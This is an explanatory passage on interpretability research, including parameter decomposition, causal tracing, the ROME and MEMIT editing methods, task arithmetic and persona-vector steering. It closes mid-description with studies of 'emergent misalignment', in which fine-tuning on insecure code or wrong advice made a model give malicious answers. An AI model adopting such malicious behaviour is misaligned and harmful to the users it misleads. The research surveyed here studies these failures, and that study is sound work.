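Parameter decomposition is an attempt to divide a model's weights into parts. Braun and colleagues introduced a version in 2025, and Bushnaq and colleagues followed that year with one that needs less compute. Both papers mostly used toy models. The 2026 paper decomposes an entire small language model, with four layers and 67 million weights.

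Each part is a simple matrix that reads one direction and writes another. If x is the vector coming in, v the direction the part reads and u the direction it writes, then

output of one part = (v · x) u

where v · x is the overlap between v and x. This is how an item in the two-weight memory works, with v as the key and u as the answer, except that the answer is now a vector. A matrix can have more parts than it has rows or columns, which leaves room for superposition.

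The method trains the parts to meet four requirements:

1. The parts add up to the original weights.
2. The model needs as few of them as possible for any one token.
3. The parts it doesn't need can be switched off, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output.
4. Each part is as simple as possible.

A separate network learns to predict which parts each token needs. Training then switches off various amounts of the others, sometimes at random and sometimes in whatever combination does the most damage.

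The third requirement rules out parts that cancel each other, where removing both does no harm but removing either one alone does. It also rules out a decomposition that reveals nothing about how the network works. For every training example, one could invent a part that gives the right output by itself, then add a final part that makes everything sum to the original weights. This would reproduce every answer, but it fails the third requirement because leaving some of the other invented parts switched on would spoil the answer.

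Bushnaq and colleagues allowed the method up to 38,912 parts, and it used about 10,000. The model needed an average of 205 of these, or about 2%, for each token. Many have recognisable roles. For example, in one layer's attention block, one part responds to the word "it", and another to "and", "or", "but" and "&".

Some of the parts are distributed over structures that researchers had previously treated as units. Many language models have an attention head that mostly looks at the previous token. In this model one head does so most strongly, but others do it too. Bushnaq and colleagues traced the behaviour to a pair of parts, each spread over several heads. Removing one of the pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other parts of the same kind had little effect. This is an example in a trained language model of something spread out physically that an engineer can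 nevertheless remove as a unit. (The two parts are needed for almost every token, so they are not an example of separate causal activity.)

Six parts in one layer respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley, but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues also tried editing the output of one of these parts to push the model towards the letter "o", which turns emoticons into surprised faces. The edit worked, but with some side effects. They compared it with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small correction to a weight matrix. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. Bushnaq and colleagues say they picked this example because it looked favourable. They left the other five parts unchanged, so the edit was presumably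 closer to an override than to a correction of everything the model knew about emoticons.

The decomposition has other weaknesses. The model predicts text almost as well as the original when all the parts are switched on, but with only the needed parts on, it does about as well as the original did after 8% to 12% of its training. The parts labelled unnecessary therefore still matter. The third requirement is also only partly met. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging way to switch off parts that the model supposedly didn't need, and measured how far its predictions moved, on a scale where 0 means no change. The result was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320.

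One argument is that complete robustness may be too much to ask, since a determined search can exploit tiny amounts of noise in otherwise inactive parts, and hardly anyone would make such an edit in practice. This is reasonable for edits that people design by hand, but less reassuring if an algorithm searches thousands of possible edits for one that raises a score, because that search could also find combinations that break the model.

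Later work tries to make the method easier to use and reduce the computing it needs. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) looks only for the parts that process a chosen set of inputs, which takes much less computing than decomposing the whole model. This would suit an engineer who has one fault to fix. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) ties the parts more closely to the model's activations, so that each part has a direction it reads, a condition for being active and a direction it writes.

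### Training with mostly zero weights

Researchers can also train a network to be easier to take apart. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which most weights had to be zero. For each of a set of simple tasks, they then looked for the smallest circuit, or set of units and connections, that could still do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text about equally well. Removing only a circuit's few units severely impaired the model's performance on the task.

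These experiments show that the circuits are sufficient and necessary for their tasks, but the same units may also serve other tasks. For editing, one would also want to know how much removing them changes the rest of the system's behaviour.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, and that this is not true of dense models. If so, an engineer could sometimes edit a sparse model one weight at a time, much like editing entries in a table.

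### Found in the network or made by the method?

The separate parts of a weight-sparse transformer are real, but its training created them. Their existence shows that a transformer can do some tasks with small, separate circuits, but not that a dense model has the same circuits in hidden form. Gao and colleagues approach that question by training a sparse model together with an existing dense one and learning linear maps that translate between their activations. This might let an engineer use what they find in the sparse model to change the dense one.

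Parameter decomposition starts with an ordinary network, so there is better reason to think its parts were already there. The parts add up to the network's actual weights. In toy models where researchers know the right answer, such methods can recover it. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available parts from half to four times the usual number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. If the parts were just artifacts of the method, it would probably have used more of them when more were available, as the transcoders did.

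But repeating the decomposition from different random starting points gave different parts. When Bushnaq and colleagues matched each part with the most similar one from another run, the average similarity was 0.28, where 1 means identical. Untrained parts scored 0.01. The score is low partly because it multiplies the similarity of the directions read by that of the directions written, so two similarities of 0.53 would give 0.28. Even so, the runs clearly did not converge on one list. Transcoders with their usual training matched much better across runs, at 0.61 to 0.81, but their scores compare single directions, and transcoders have the problem of feature splitting.

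Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network has one correct set of parts. There may be many equally good ways to divide it. The two-weight memory suggests why, since many different pairs of items add up to its weights (2, 1), and we can't tell from the weights alone which pair is the real one. The questions people ask the memory narrow down the possible pairs. Similarly, a network's decomposition depends on the text that researchers run through it and on how they define a simple part.

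An engineer needn't worry much if the same weights can be divided into parts in more than one way, since two divisions could both support good edits. It matters more for the claim that a particular piece of know-how has its own structure. If one division gives that know-how a part to itself and another, equally good division spreads it over six, the claim is true only relative to a division.

### Is this the hidden encoding?

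Ramsey and colleagues found it hard to make sense of the idea that one stored item could be active while another, stored in the same weights, was not. They conceded that their argument would be in serious trouble if someone discovered functionally discrete items hidden in distributed networks. The recent results provide some evidence of such items. In the small language model, only about 2% of the parts are needed for a given token, which looks a lot like separate causal activity. We can therefore no longer infer from distributed storage alone that a network has no separable parts.

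Their argument was about beliefs, though, and these parts do not look like beliefs. A part that responds to "and" and "but" has a recognisable function, but it isn't true or false. Another language model labelled the parts from examples of the text on which each is active, and it described one as lacking any clear pattern. Bushnaq and colleagues also suspect that some parts have two unrelated functions, depending on whether the overlap with the incoming vector is positive or negative.

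Even a simple rule can involve many parts. When the model has read "u, v" after an opening angle bracket, it gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing one part lowers this to 0.158, removing another lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. With both removed, the model favours other closing symbols, so these two parts seem to help choose the right kind of bracket. Other parts handle the rest of the prediction. Fourteen parts can make the prediction when all the others are off, but not when the others are switched on in the most damaging amounts. For a similar prediction two tokens earlier, right after the "u", the set that passes this test has 162 parts.

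The best evidence is for separable processing steps, such as looking at the previous token or choosing between brackets. These steps are know-how in the broad sense, and engineers may well want to change them. There is much less such evidence for a stored proposition like "Dogs have fur". A small model that mostly predicts syntax and punctuation may be a poor place to look for one. In a larger model, a convincing case would be a part, or a stable group of parts, whose removal changes the model's answers about dogs and fur however the question is worded, but does not change its answers about cats.

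## Whether the place where a fact is found is the place to edit it

People who want to correct one fact in a language model usually start with that fact, look for the place where the model handles it, and edit that place, rather than first dividing the whole model into parts.

1. Tracing shows which activations carry the fact while the model answers a question about it.
2. The weights that produce those activations store the fact.
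3. So an engineer who wants to change the fact should change those weights.

All three lines hold for the table of capitals. If we watch which cell the look-up routine reads, we find the French row, which stores the answer and is the right thing to overwrite. For language models, there is good evidence for line 1, but lines 2 and 3 are in doubt.

### Tracing a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, which runs a model on the same sentence three times. Suppose the sentence is "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the correct next word is "Seattle".

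1. In the clean run, the model reads the sentence normally, and the experimenter records every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer, and the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, the experimenter adds the same noise, but at one token and one layer puts back the activation from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

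The effect of an activation is the difference it makes to the right answer:

effect = probability of "Seattle" in the restored run − probability of "Seattle" in the corrupted run

Repeating the restored run for every token and layer gives a map of where the sentence's information about the Space Needle matters.

Meng and his co-authors did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one activation near the end of the sentence, in the last layers, recovered much of the loss, as expected, since the model has nearly finished its answer there. But there was also an early site in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, where restoring a single activation at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Most of the effect at this site seemed to come from the feed-forward blocks. Restoring only their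 contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

From this they proposed that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers take in a subject and output what the model has memorised about it, and that attention later copies that output to the end of the sentence. They also conjectured that any of these blocks could store a given fact equally well.

Other researchers have found the same two sites in other models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports them in all four models traced, including models that fill in blanked-out words instead of writing from left to right. The division of labour between feed-forward blocks and attention is less certain. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports that it is unstable and doesn't appear in the traces of many individual facts.

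### The rank-one edit

Meng and his co-authors built ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to test their proposal. It treats part of a feed-forward block as a larger version of the memory with two weights. The activations of the block's neurons form the key k, and the matrix W holds the direction each neuron adds to the output, so the block's output is Wk. An edit has three steps.

First, ROME finds the key for the subject, k\*. It runs the model on about 50 short random texts that each end with the subject's name, and averages the neurons' activations at the name's last token. Then it searches for a value, v\*, which is an output vector that would make the model give the new answer if the block produced it at that token. The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the model doesn't lose track of what sort of thing the Space Needle is. Finally, ROME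 changes the weights:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here Wk\* is the block's current output for the subject, so v\* − Wk\* is the change in output that the edit must make. The matrix C = KKᵀ summarises the keys found in a sample of Wikipedia text, each of which is a column of K. The raised T turns columns into rows. The edit is called "rank one" because the change to W is a single column, Λ, times a single row. Multiplying the new W by k\* gives exactly v\*.

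C⁻¹ steers the change away from directions that other keys use. In the two-weight memory with overlapping keys, the formula subtracts (0, 2.5), the edit that removed one answer and left the other alone. A language model has far too many keys for an edit to leave every other answer unchanged, so the formula only keeps the total disturbance as small as possible.

Meng and his co-authors tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements to insert. In the table, success is the percentage of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one. The paraphrase score is the same percentage for reworded prompts. The neighbour score is the percentage of prompts about similar subjects, such as other buildings in Seattle, for which the old answer is still true and remains more probable than the new one.

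| Model and method | Success | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

These results were impressive for 2022, but they only compare the probabilities of the new and old answers, so a model can pass without ever writing the new one. ROME's edits also work in only one direction. Changing the Space Needle's location doesn't change how the model completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs a separate edit.

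When Meng and his co-authors tried ROME at every layer, the edits carried over to paraphrases best around layer 18, close to the early site. They took this as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts. But both the tracing and editing results were averages over many facts. If line 3 is right, the match should also hold for individual facts, so a fact that traces to layer 20 should be easier to change there than one that traces to layer 5.

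### Whether tracing predicts where edits work

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Peter Hase and three colleagues tested whether the place where a fact is found is the place to edit it. They used GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, and chose 652 facts from CounterFact that it already completed correctly. They traced each fact through the feed-forward blocks, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time, and then tried a ROME edit at each of nine layers. The tracing located many facts in layers well outside the range that ROME and MEMIT normally edit.

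They measured success by how much of the possible improvement an edit achieved:

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

where p is the probability of the new answer. An edit that raises it from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.7/0.8, or 0.875.

At layer 6, where ROME usually edits GPT-J, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and his colleagues found that the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, while the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer raised the share explained to only 94.8%.

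That figure is weaker evidence against tracing than it looks. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation among the other layers for tracing to predict. The high scores are still a problem for line 3, because if an edit works at nearly every layer, the fact's location can hardly matter. But they don't show whether tracing would help with an editing method that fails more often.

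The rest of the experiment deals with this. Hase and his colleagues also used MEMIT, which spread its change over five layers, and fine-tuning with a limit on how far each weight could move, on either one layer or five. They varied the task as well:

- Error Injection inserts a false answer, as in the original test.
- Tracing Reversal makes the model give whatever answer it gave when noise hid the subject.
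- Fact Erasure makes the true answer less likely.
- Fact Amplification makes the true answer more likely.
- Fact Forcing makes the model give the true answer even when noise hides the subject.

Across these combinations, the choice of layer accounted for 58.5% of the variation on average. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Knowing where a fact is did not help with erasing it, though one might have expected it to. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second set of facts, for another way of localising them, and for scores based on paraphrases or neighbours.

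Tracing helped most for Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, where it added about 3 points, compared with about 1.5 in the other experiments. Hase and his colleagues concluded by elimination that the reason was the noisy input, which Fact Forcing shares with causal tracing. Erasure and Amplification push the true answer in opposite directions and gave similar results, so the direction wasn't the cause. Injection, Reversal and Amplification aim at different answers and also gave similar results, which ruled out the choice of answer. The noise explanation makes sense because an edit that succeeds at Fact Forcing has to supply the information that the noise destroyed, as a restored activation does. Even in this case, editing the same early-to-middle layer for every fact worked better than choosing the layer by tracing, and Fact Forcing has little practical use.

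Hase and his colleagues suggest that an edit can work at a layer where tracing doesn't find the fact because it overrides the stored fact. Since every layer adds to the residual stream, a large contribution from one layer may outweigh those of several others. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They admit that this is puzzling, because swapping layers badly damages a transformer, which suggests that it matters where information enters. Still, the masks that undid thousands of edits at once are good evidence for overriding, since the old answers came back. Benz and colleagues saw something similar on a small scale. Causal tracing pointed to layer 7 for Elon Musk's birthplace, but their edit also worked at layer 17, with much the same results.

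An engineer can also test several places to edit instead of inferring the right one from where the fact is found. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) traces facts in the model Gemma-2-2B and chooses layers 3 to 10, but it also compares eight candidate bands of layers by making the same 1,000 edits in each.

### Passing through and being stored

One defence of tracing is that it shows where a fact passes through a model, which may not be where the fact is stored. Restoring an activation at layer 15 puts back everything that the first 15 layers worked out about the Space Needle, so if the model then answers correctly, an earlier layer may have supplied the fact. Hase and his colleagues take roughly this view. They think tracing reveals where a model's activations carry factual information, which needn't be the best place to intervene.

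*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) summarises a common account in which models recall facts in stages. Feed-forward blocks add many attributes to the subject's vector. Meanwhile, information about the relation, such as "is in downtown", moves to the last token, and attention then extracts the attribute that completes the sentence. Activations at any of these stages can have a large effect on the answer.

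Meng and his co-authors had partly anticipated this objection. In one experiment they restored an early activation but kept the later feed-forward blocks at that token as they were when the subject was noisy. Restoring the lowest layers then had little effect. Freezing attention instead did not weaken the effect in this way. The middle feed-forward blocks therefore do necessary processing on the subject rather than just passing it along. This is better evidence for line 2 than the basic trace, but a block can be necessary for processing a fact without being the only place that holds it.

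Some knowledge also seems to be stored in several places. Benz and colleagues found that the traced layer varied with the wording for both the Space Needle and the Eiffel Tower, although "Seattle" was already among the model's ten most likely next tokens for the Space Needle by layer 3. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) looks at general rules, which can appear as a formula, a description in words or a particular instance. In the models it traced, the formula and the description peaked in earlier layers and the instances in middle ones. An engineer who edited such a rule in only one of these places might correct the formula and leave the instances wrong.

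### Choosing the site by its mechanism

Causal tracing might also be the wrong kind of localisation. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, confirm that it is a poor guide to editing, since edits at the sites it picked often did no better than updating the entire model. They argue that tracing measures only effects on the final answer, and so tends to pick out the parts that extract a fact and put it into the required form. They propose editing the parts that look the fact up instead.

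Their main example was the sports that athletes play. To find the look-up stage, they trained simple classifiers (probes) to read an athlete's sport from each layer's activations, and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. CounterFact has too many different answers for this method, so there they worked backwards from the output, first finding the components that write the answer directly to it and then the feed-forward blocks that supply those components. They fine-tuned only the chosen parts of three models with seven to nine billion weights each, and gave the main methods they compared the same number of trainable weights.

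In one task, models were edited to assign 16 or 64 athletes the wrong sport, with prompts of the form "Fact: [athlete] plays the sport of". On multiple-choice questions about the same athletes, models edited at the look-up stage chose the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere.

The researchers also tried to recover the old facts by retraining each edited model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and testing it on the other half. This recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten facts when the edit site was chosen by causal tracing, but only about 20% when the edit was at the look-up stage. Their probe results suggest a reason for the difference, because they could still read the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers of models edited at traced sites.

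The retraining result comes from only one task. When Guo and colleagues reassigned everyone who played a given sport to golf, the retraining test was uninformative, because a model that relearns half the basketball players can infer the sport of the other half. With CounterFact, the old facts hardly came back whichever site they edited. Finding the look-up stage also took manual analysis for each kind of fact. But the multiple-choice advantage appeared for CounterFact too, and on average in all three models, so it seems to be real.

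I think the two sets of results are compatible. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* mostly scores an edit by whether the model gives the new answer to the same prompt or a similar one, and by that standard editing almost any layer works. Guo and colleagues also test whether the old answer remains in the model and can be recovered another way. An engineer removing a dangerous or private fact needs the old answer to be unrecoverable, and for that the location of the edit does appear to matter.

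### What a successful edit proves

Researchers often take a successful edit as evidence that the fact is stored where they made the edit. ROME's own results show that this evidence is weak, because success at layer 6 can't establish that a fact is stored there if an edit at layer 17 works nearly as well.

Wang and Veitch's truthfulness experiment shows how such evidence can look strong and still mislead. The original method chose 16 heads by how well a probe on each could separate truthful from untruthful answers, then edited each head by adding the difference between its average activations for the two kinds of answer. These simple edits worked better at the chosen heads than at random ones, but trained edits often worked about as well at either.

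The chosen heads' original advantage came more from the edits than from the heads themselves. The method used the same activations to choose the heads and to design the edits, so a head where the probe did badly probably also got a poor edit. None of the single heads that worked as well as full fine-tuning had high probe accuracy. The chosen heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice scores, so they may be special in some other way. A fair test of a site should compare the best edit there with the best edit elsewhere.

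### Scores under realistic testing

How well these edits work depends a great deal on the test. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out that standard tests make the task easier for the model. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the test supplies "Wilhelm" before the model predicts the next token, whatever the model would have written, and doesn't score anything after "Röntgen".

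Yang and his co-authors collected 19,249 ordinary questions and edited each model only on those it had got wrong, which is closer to real repair than inserting falsehoods. They then let the edited models write freely. On Llama-2-7b-chat, six editing methods averaged 38.5% accuracy, while standard tests usually give about 96%. Accuracy ranged from 1.2% for GRACE to 61.1% for a form of fine-tuning, with ROME at 58.5%.

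Much of the drop comes from what the models write after the answer. On Llama-3-8B, ROME scored 95.4% when the test cut the output at the right length and 47.8% when the output ran until the model stopped on its own. One edited model gave Röntgen's name correctly and then kept repeating it. Another answered "April 1st" and then added that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. The lack of instructions in the prompts explains part of the drop, because ROME's score fell less when instructions were included, from 78.3% to 55.6%.

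Edited models can also fail on negated prompts. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports that after MEMIT edits, models gave the new answer to 98.0% of ordinary prompts and also to 95.7% of negated ones, where it is wrong. Unedited models can mishandle negation too, so the edits may not fully explain the errors. But the result is consistent with the idea that an edit links an answer to a subject's name without changing much else.

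### Damage from one edit and from many

Occasionally a single ROME edit severely damages a model. When Benz and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place China in Antarctica, using a prompt that began with "China", the model's perplexity (how badly it predicts ordinary text) rose fiftyfold. This can happen because ROME's update formula divides by (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*, so the change to the weights is enormous when that number is tiny. Such collapses seem to occur when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. Similar edits about Sri Lanka, which is more than one token, and about Germany in the middle of a sentence did not cause this damage.

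Making many edits in a row is a more general problem. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 successive edits, ROME's score under realistic testing fell to 0.1%. New edits disrupted earlier ones, and later edits were also less effective. GRACE, which keeps its edits in a separate module, left unrelated answers unchanged but almost never produced the new answers.

Newer methods have not solved this. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from* (2026) tests five combinations of model and method on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25%. After 1,000 edits, three of the five scored close to that, including AlphaEdit on a Qwen model (27.5%) and MEMIT on a Mistral model (24%). MEMIT on Qwen still scored 60.5%. Throughout, the edited facts scored 100% and the neighbour scores looked normal, so an engineer can't rely on a neighbour test to check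 whether the rest of the model still works. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that every method it tested on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declines in the long run, though at different rates.

*CRANE* (2026) studies models for text and images that write out their reasoning before they answer. It reports that methods that change the weights deeply enough for an edit to carry over to new questions also destroy the format of that reasoning.

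### Which other answers should change

All this damage is spillover, but a good edit should also change some other answers. If an engineer edits a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model's answers about which country the tower is in and which river runs through its city should change too, but not its answers about the tower's height or the location of the Arc de Triomphe. Researchers call both the wanted and unwanted changes "ripple effects", though *ChainEdit* (2025) distinguishes them. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) traces the unwanted ones mainly to correlations between facts in the model's internal space, where facts can lie close together without following from one another.

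Cohen, Biran and colleagues test for both in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). In one example, they give the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Question after the edit | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Changes to Prince |
| What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Can now be Carminowe's |
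| Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince)? | Can now be Carminowe |
| Who is Prince Roger Nelson's sibling? | Can now be Carminowe |
| Is Tyka Nelson still Prince's sibling? | Stays the same |
| Who is Prince's mother? | Stays the same |

Cohen and his co-authors counted only successful edits and questions that the model could answer beforehand. Edits nearly always carried over to another name for the same subject. On GPT-2 XL, however, ROME got only 26.5% of the direct logical consequences right, and about 38% of the answers that combine the edit with another fact. It also preserved only 37.6% of the subject's other facts that should have stayed the same. Among the 200 ROME failures they examined on each of three models, the model kept its old answer in only about a quarter. In the rest, it gave another wrong answer or did not answer.

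The two kinds of change are harder to tell apart than they appear in the table. Cohen and his co-authors generate some of their questions from the rule that siblings share a mother. Under that rule, this edit would give Prince a new mother, but according to the last row his mother must stay the same. One could instead give Carminowe a new mother, or make the two men half-brothers.

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that this difficulty is general. Deciding what else to believe after learning something new is the problem of belief revision, which philosophers have worked on for decades without agreeing on a solution. An edit is often compatible with many possible worlds. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, somebody may have moved it last year, and old photographs would still show it in Paris. Or Eiffel may have built it in Rome, and old photographs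 would show it there. The edit comes with no source or context to show which is true. What a rational agent should conclude also depends on its other beliefs, and nobody has a full list of a language model's beliefs, if it has any.

To get around this, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which the right conclusions are known. They trained a small transformer, with 83 million weights, on sentences about people and things, some of whose properties depend on others. For example, where someone studied affects their likely occupation. An ideal reasoner would work out the probability of an occupation by adding up over all the schools the person might have attended:

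P(occupation) = sum over schools of P(occupation | school) × P(school)

Suppose an edit makes it 95% likely that a woman studied at a university where 60% of graduates become politicians, and 5% likely that she studied at another where 10% do. The probability that she is a politician should then be 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 57.5%.

Hase and colleagues edited the transformer with a small rank-one form of fine-tuning. The model learned every new fact, and its answers about other people hardly changed. But when an edit should have changed the most likely answer to a related question about the same person, such as their occupation, the model gave the right new answer only 1% of the time. The model was tiny and hadn't learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean even before the edits, so a larger one might do better. Still, there is reason to expect this kind of failure, because the training text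 stated people's occupations as well as their schools, so the model could memorise both. If it stores them separately, a more precise edit to the school is more likely to leave the occupation unchanged.

Stating the new fact in the prompt avoids some of these problems. Cohen and colleagues put "Imagine that" and the edited fact before each question, without changing the weights. On the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model, this scored 29 percentage points higher than ROME on average. The model can combine the new fact with other facts it has stored as it answers, and nobody has to find where the old fact is stored. However, the change lasts only while the sentence is in the prompt.

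## Editing skills and dispositions

An engineer who edits a model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome can check the edit by asking the model where the tower is. But no single question can show whether a model has lost the ability to use Spanish or stopped being sarcastic, because a skill like Spanish affects many different outputs, and a disposition, or tendency to behave in a certain way, can affect every answer. The engineer therefore has to choose a set of tests and a score that counts as success, and another engineer might reasonably choose differently.

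It is also harder to say what should stay the same. Reading Spanish takes some knowledge of people, places and punctuation that reading English also takes, so an engineer who removes a model's Spanish wants to keep that knowledge. Biology overlaps with medicine in a similar way. When Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a model on Wikipedia without its biology articles, the model also became worse at predicting articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, even though it had trained on those. Some loss in neighbouring subjects therefore seems unavoidable, and there is no agreed limit, so researchers use rules of thumb. In one test for removing a skill, *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) requires the model to keep at least 95% of its performance on a separate control task.

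That rule doesn't suit dispositions very well, because an edit that makes a model less sarcastic may change the wording of almost every answer. A tester then has to judge whether the content stayed correct while the tone changed.

### Skills that fit in a few thousand weights

Engineers often give a model a new skill by fine-tuning it, which can alter every weight. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, asked how many of those changes the skill needs. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, an older language model with about 100 million weights, on 13 tasks, such as telling whether a review is positive. Then they combined the models from before and after fine-tuning:

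grafted weights = old weights + mask × (fine-tuned weights − old weights)

The grafted model takes the fine-tuned value where the mask has a 1 and keeps the old value where the mask has a 0. Panigrahi and his co-authors searched for masks with very few 1s that still let the grafted model do the task well.

Fewer than 8,500 weights, or about 0.01% of the model, were enough to keep roughly 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance. Average accuracy fell from 92% to 91.3% on single-sentence tasks and from 84.3% to 80.9% on sentence-pair tasks. Choosing the weights with the largest changes worked much worse for sets this small.

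They also trained one model on eight tasks at once and searched for each task's weights separately. The sets overlapped very little, and grafting one set helped mainly with its own task and similar ones. The benefit was sometimes one-way, as when the weights for one paraphrasing task helped with a second but not vice versa.

Whether such a small graft exists depends on how the engineer trains the model. Panigrahi and colleagues mostly used plain gradient descent. When they fine-tuned on a single task with AdamW, a more popular algorithm, they found no small graft that performed well unless the training also penalised the total change in the weights. Two models can therefore have the same skill even if only one of them has it in a small, identifiable set of weights.

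The graft also depends on the rest of the model. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the other weights to zero, rather than to their values from before fine-tuning, even a mask that kept 90% of the weights preserved none of the skill without retraining. The 8,500 weights hold what fine-tuning added to a model that could already process English, which is much less than the task requires.

### Adding and subtracting skills

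Task arithmetic uses the whole change instead of searching for a small part of it. A task vector, as *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025) defines it, is the difference between a model's weights after fine-tuning and before. An engineer can add several of these to the original model:

new weights = old weights + a₁ × (task vector 1) + a₂ × (task vector 2)

A negative amount subtracts a skill. Subtraction worked cleanly in the two-weight memory because the two keys didn't overlap and each item always added the same amount. Neither condition necessarily holds in a language model.

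*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) uses the term "weight disentanglement" for the condition that task arithmetic needs, which is roughly that different directions of change in the weights affect different tasks. In experiments on CLIP, a model that relates images to text, task arithmetic worked better when the researchers fine-tuned a linear approximation of the model instead of the model itself. In a linear approximation, as in the two-weight memory, each change to the weights adds a fixed amount to the output. Here too, the training method affected how separable the model's skills were.

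### Directions for traits

Work on dispositions has mostly used steering. A persona vector is a direction in the residual stream that goes with a personality trait. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, use the standard recipe, which resembles the one that gave Astra its loop direction:

persona vector = average activation in responses that show the trait − average activation in responses that don't

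The responses come from prompting the model to behave one way or the other.

Zeng and colleagues tested 53 traits on two models, whereas earlier studies had each covered only a few, such as sycophancy. An AI judge scored how strongly each response showed the trait, from 0 to 100, and the researchers sorted the traits by the results.

| Kind of trait | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Steerable (weak at first, and steering adds at least 10 points) | 28 | 18 |
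| Natural (already at 70 or above, and steering adds 10 points at most) | 24 | 29 |
| Intractable (weak at first, and steering fails) | 1 | 6 |

Nearly half the traits in one model and more than half in the other therefore barely moved. All nine task-related traits, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models. But a trait that starts near the top of the scale has little room to rise, so this doesn't show that its vector has no influence. Testing that would require steering away from the trait, and the results of doing so are hard to predict. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) reports that steering towards traits like altruism and steering away from them had consistently asymmetric effects. It also reports that what a model said could diverge from the strategy it played, so an edit might make a model talk more generously without making it act more generously.

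Traits can also interfere with each other. Zeng and colleagues tested all 171 pairs of 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B by adding both traits' vectors at once. In some pairs of steerable traits, both scores fell by more than 20 points compared with steering for one trait alone, but this never happened when one of the two was natural. The researchers added both vectors at full strength, though, and *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) notes that stronger steering can make a model less coherent. Some of these drops may therefore come from the combined strength of the vectors rather than from conflict between the traits.

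### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure answers. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called "emergent misalignment". The finding made the search for trait directions more urgent, because a small change in training had altered the model's behaviour well beyond coding.

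Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They used a sparse autoencoder with a dictionary of 2.1 million directions to find what had changed inside the model.

1. They ran the model on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and picked the 1,000 directions whose activation had risen most.
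2. They steered the original model along each of these, and kept the ten that produced the most malicious or unethical answers while the model stayed coherent.
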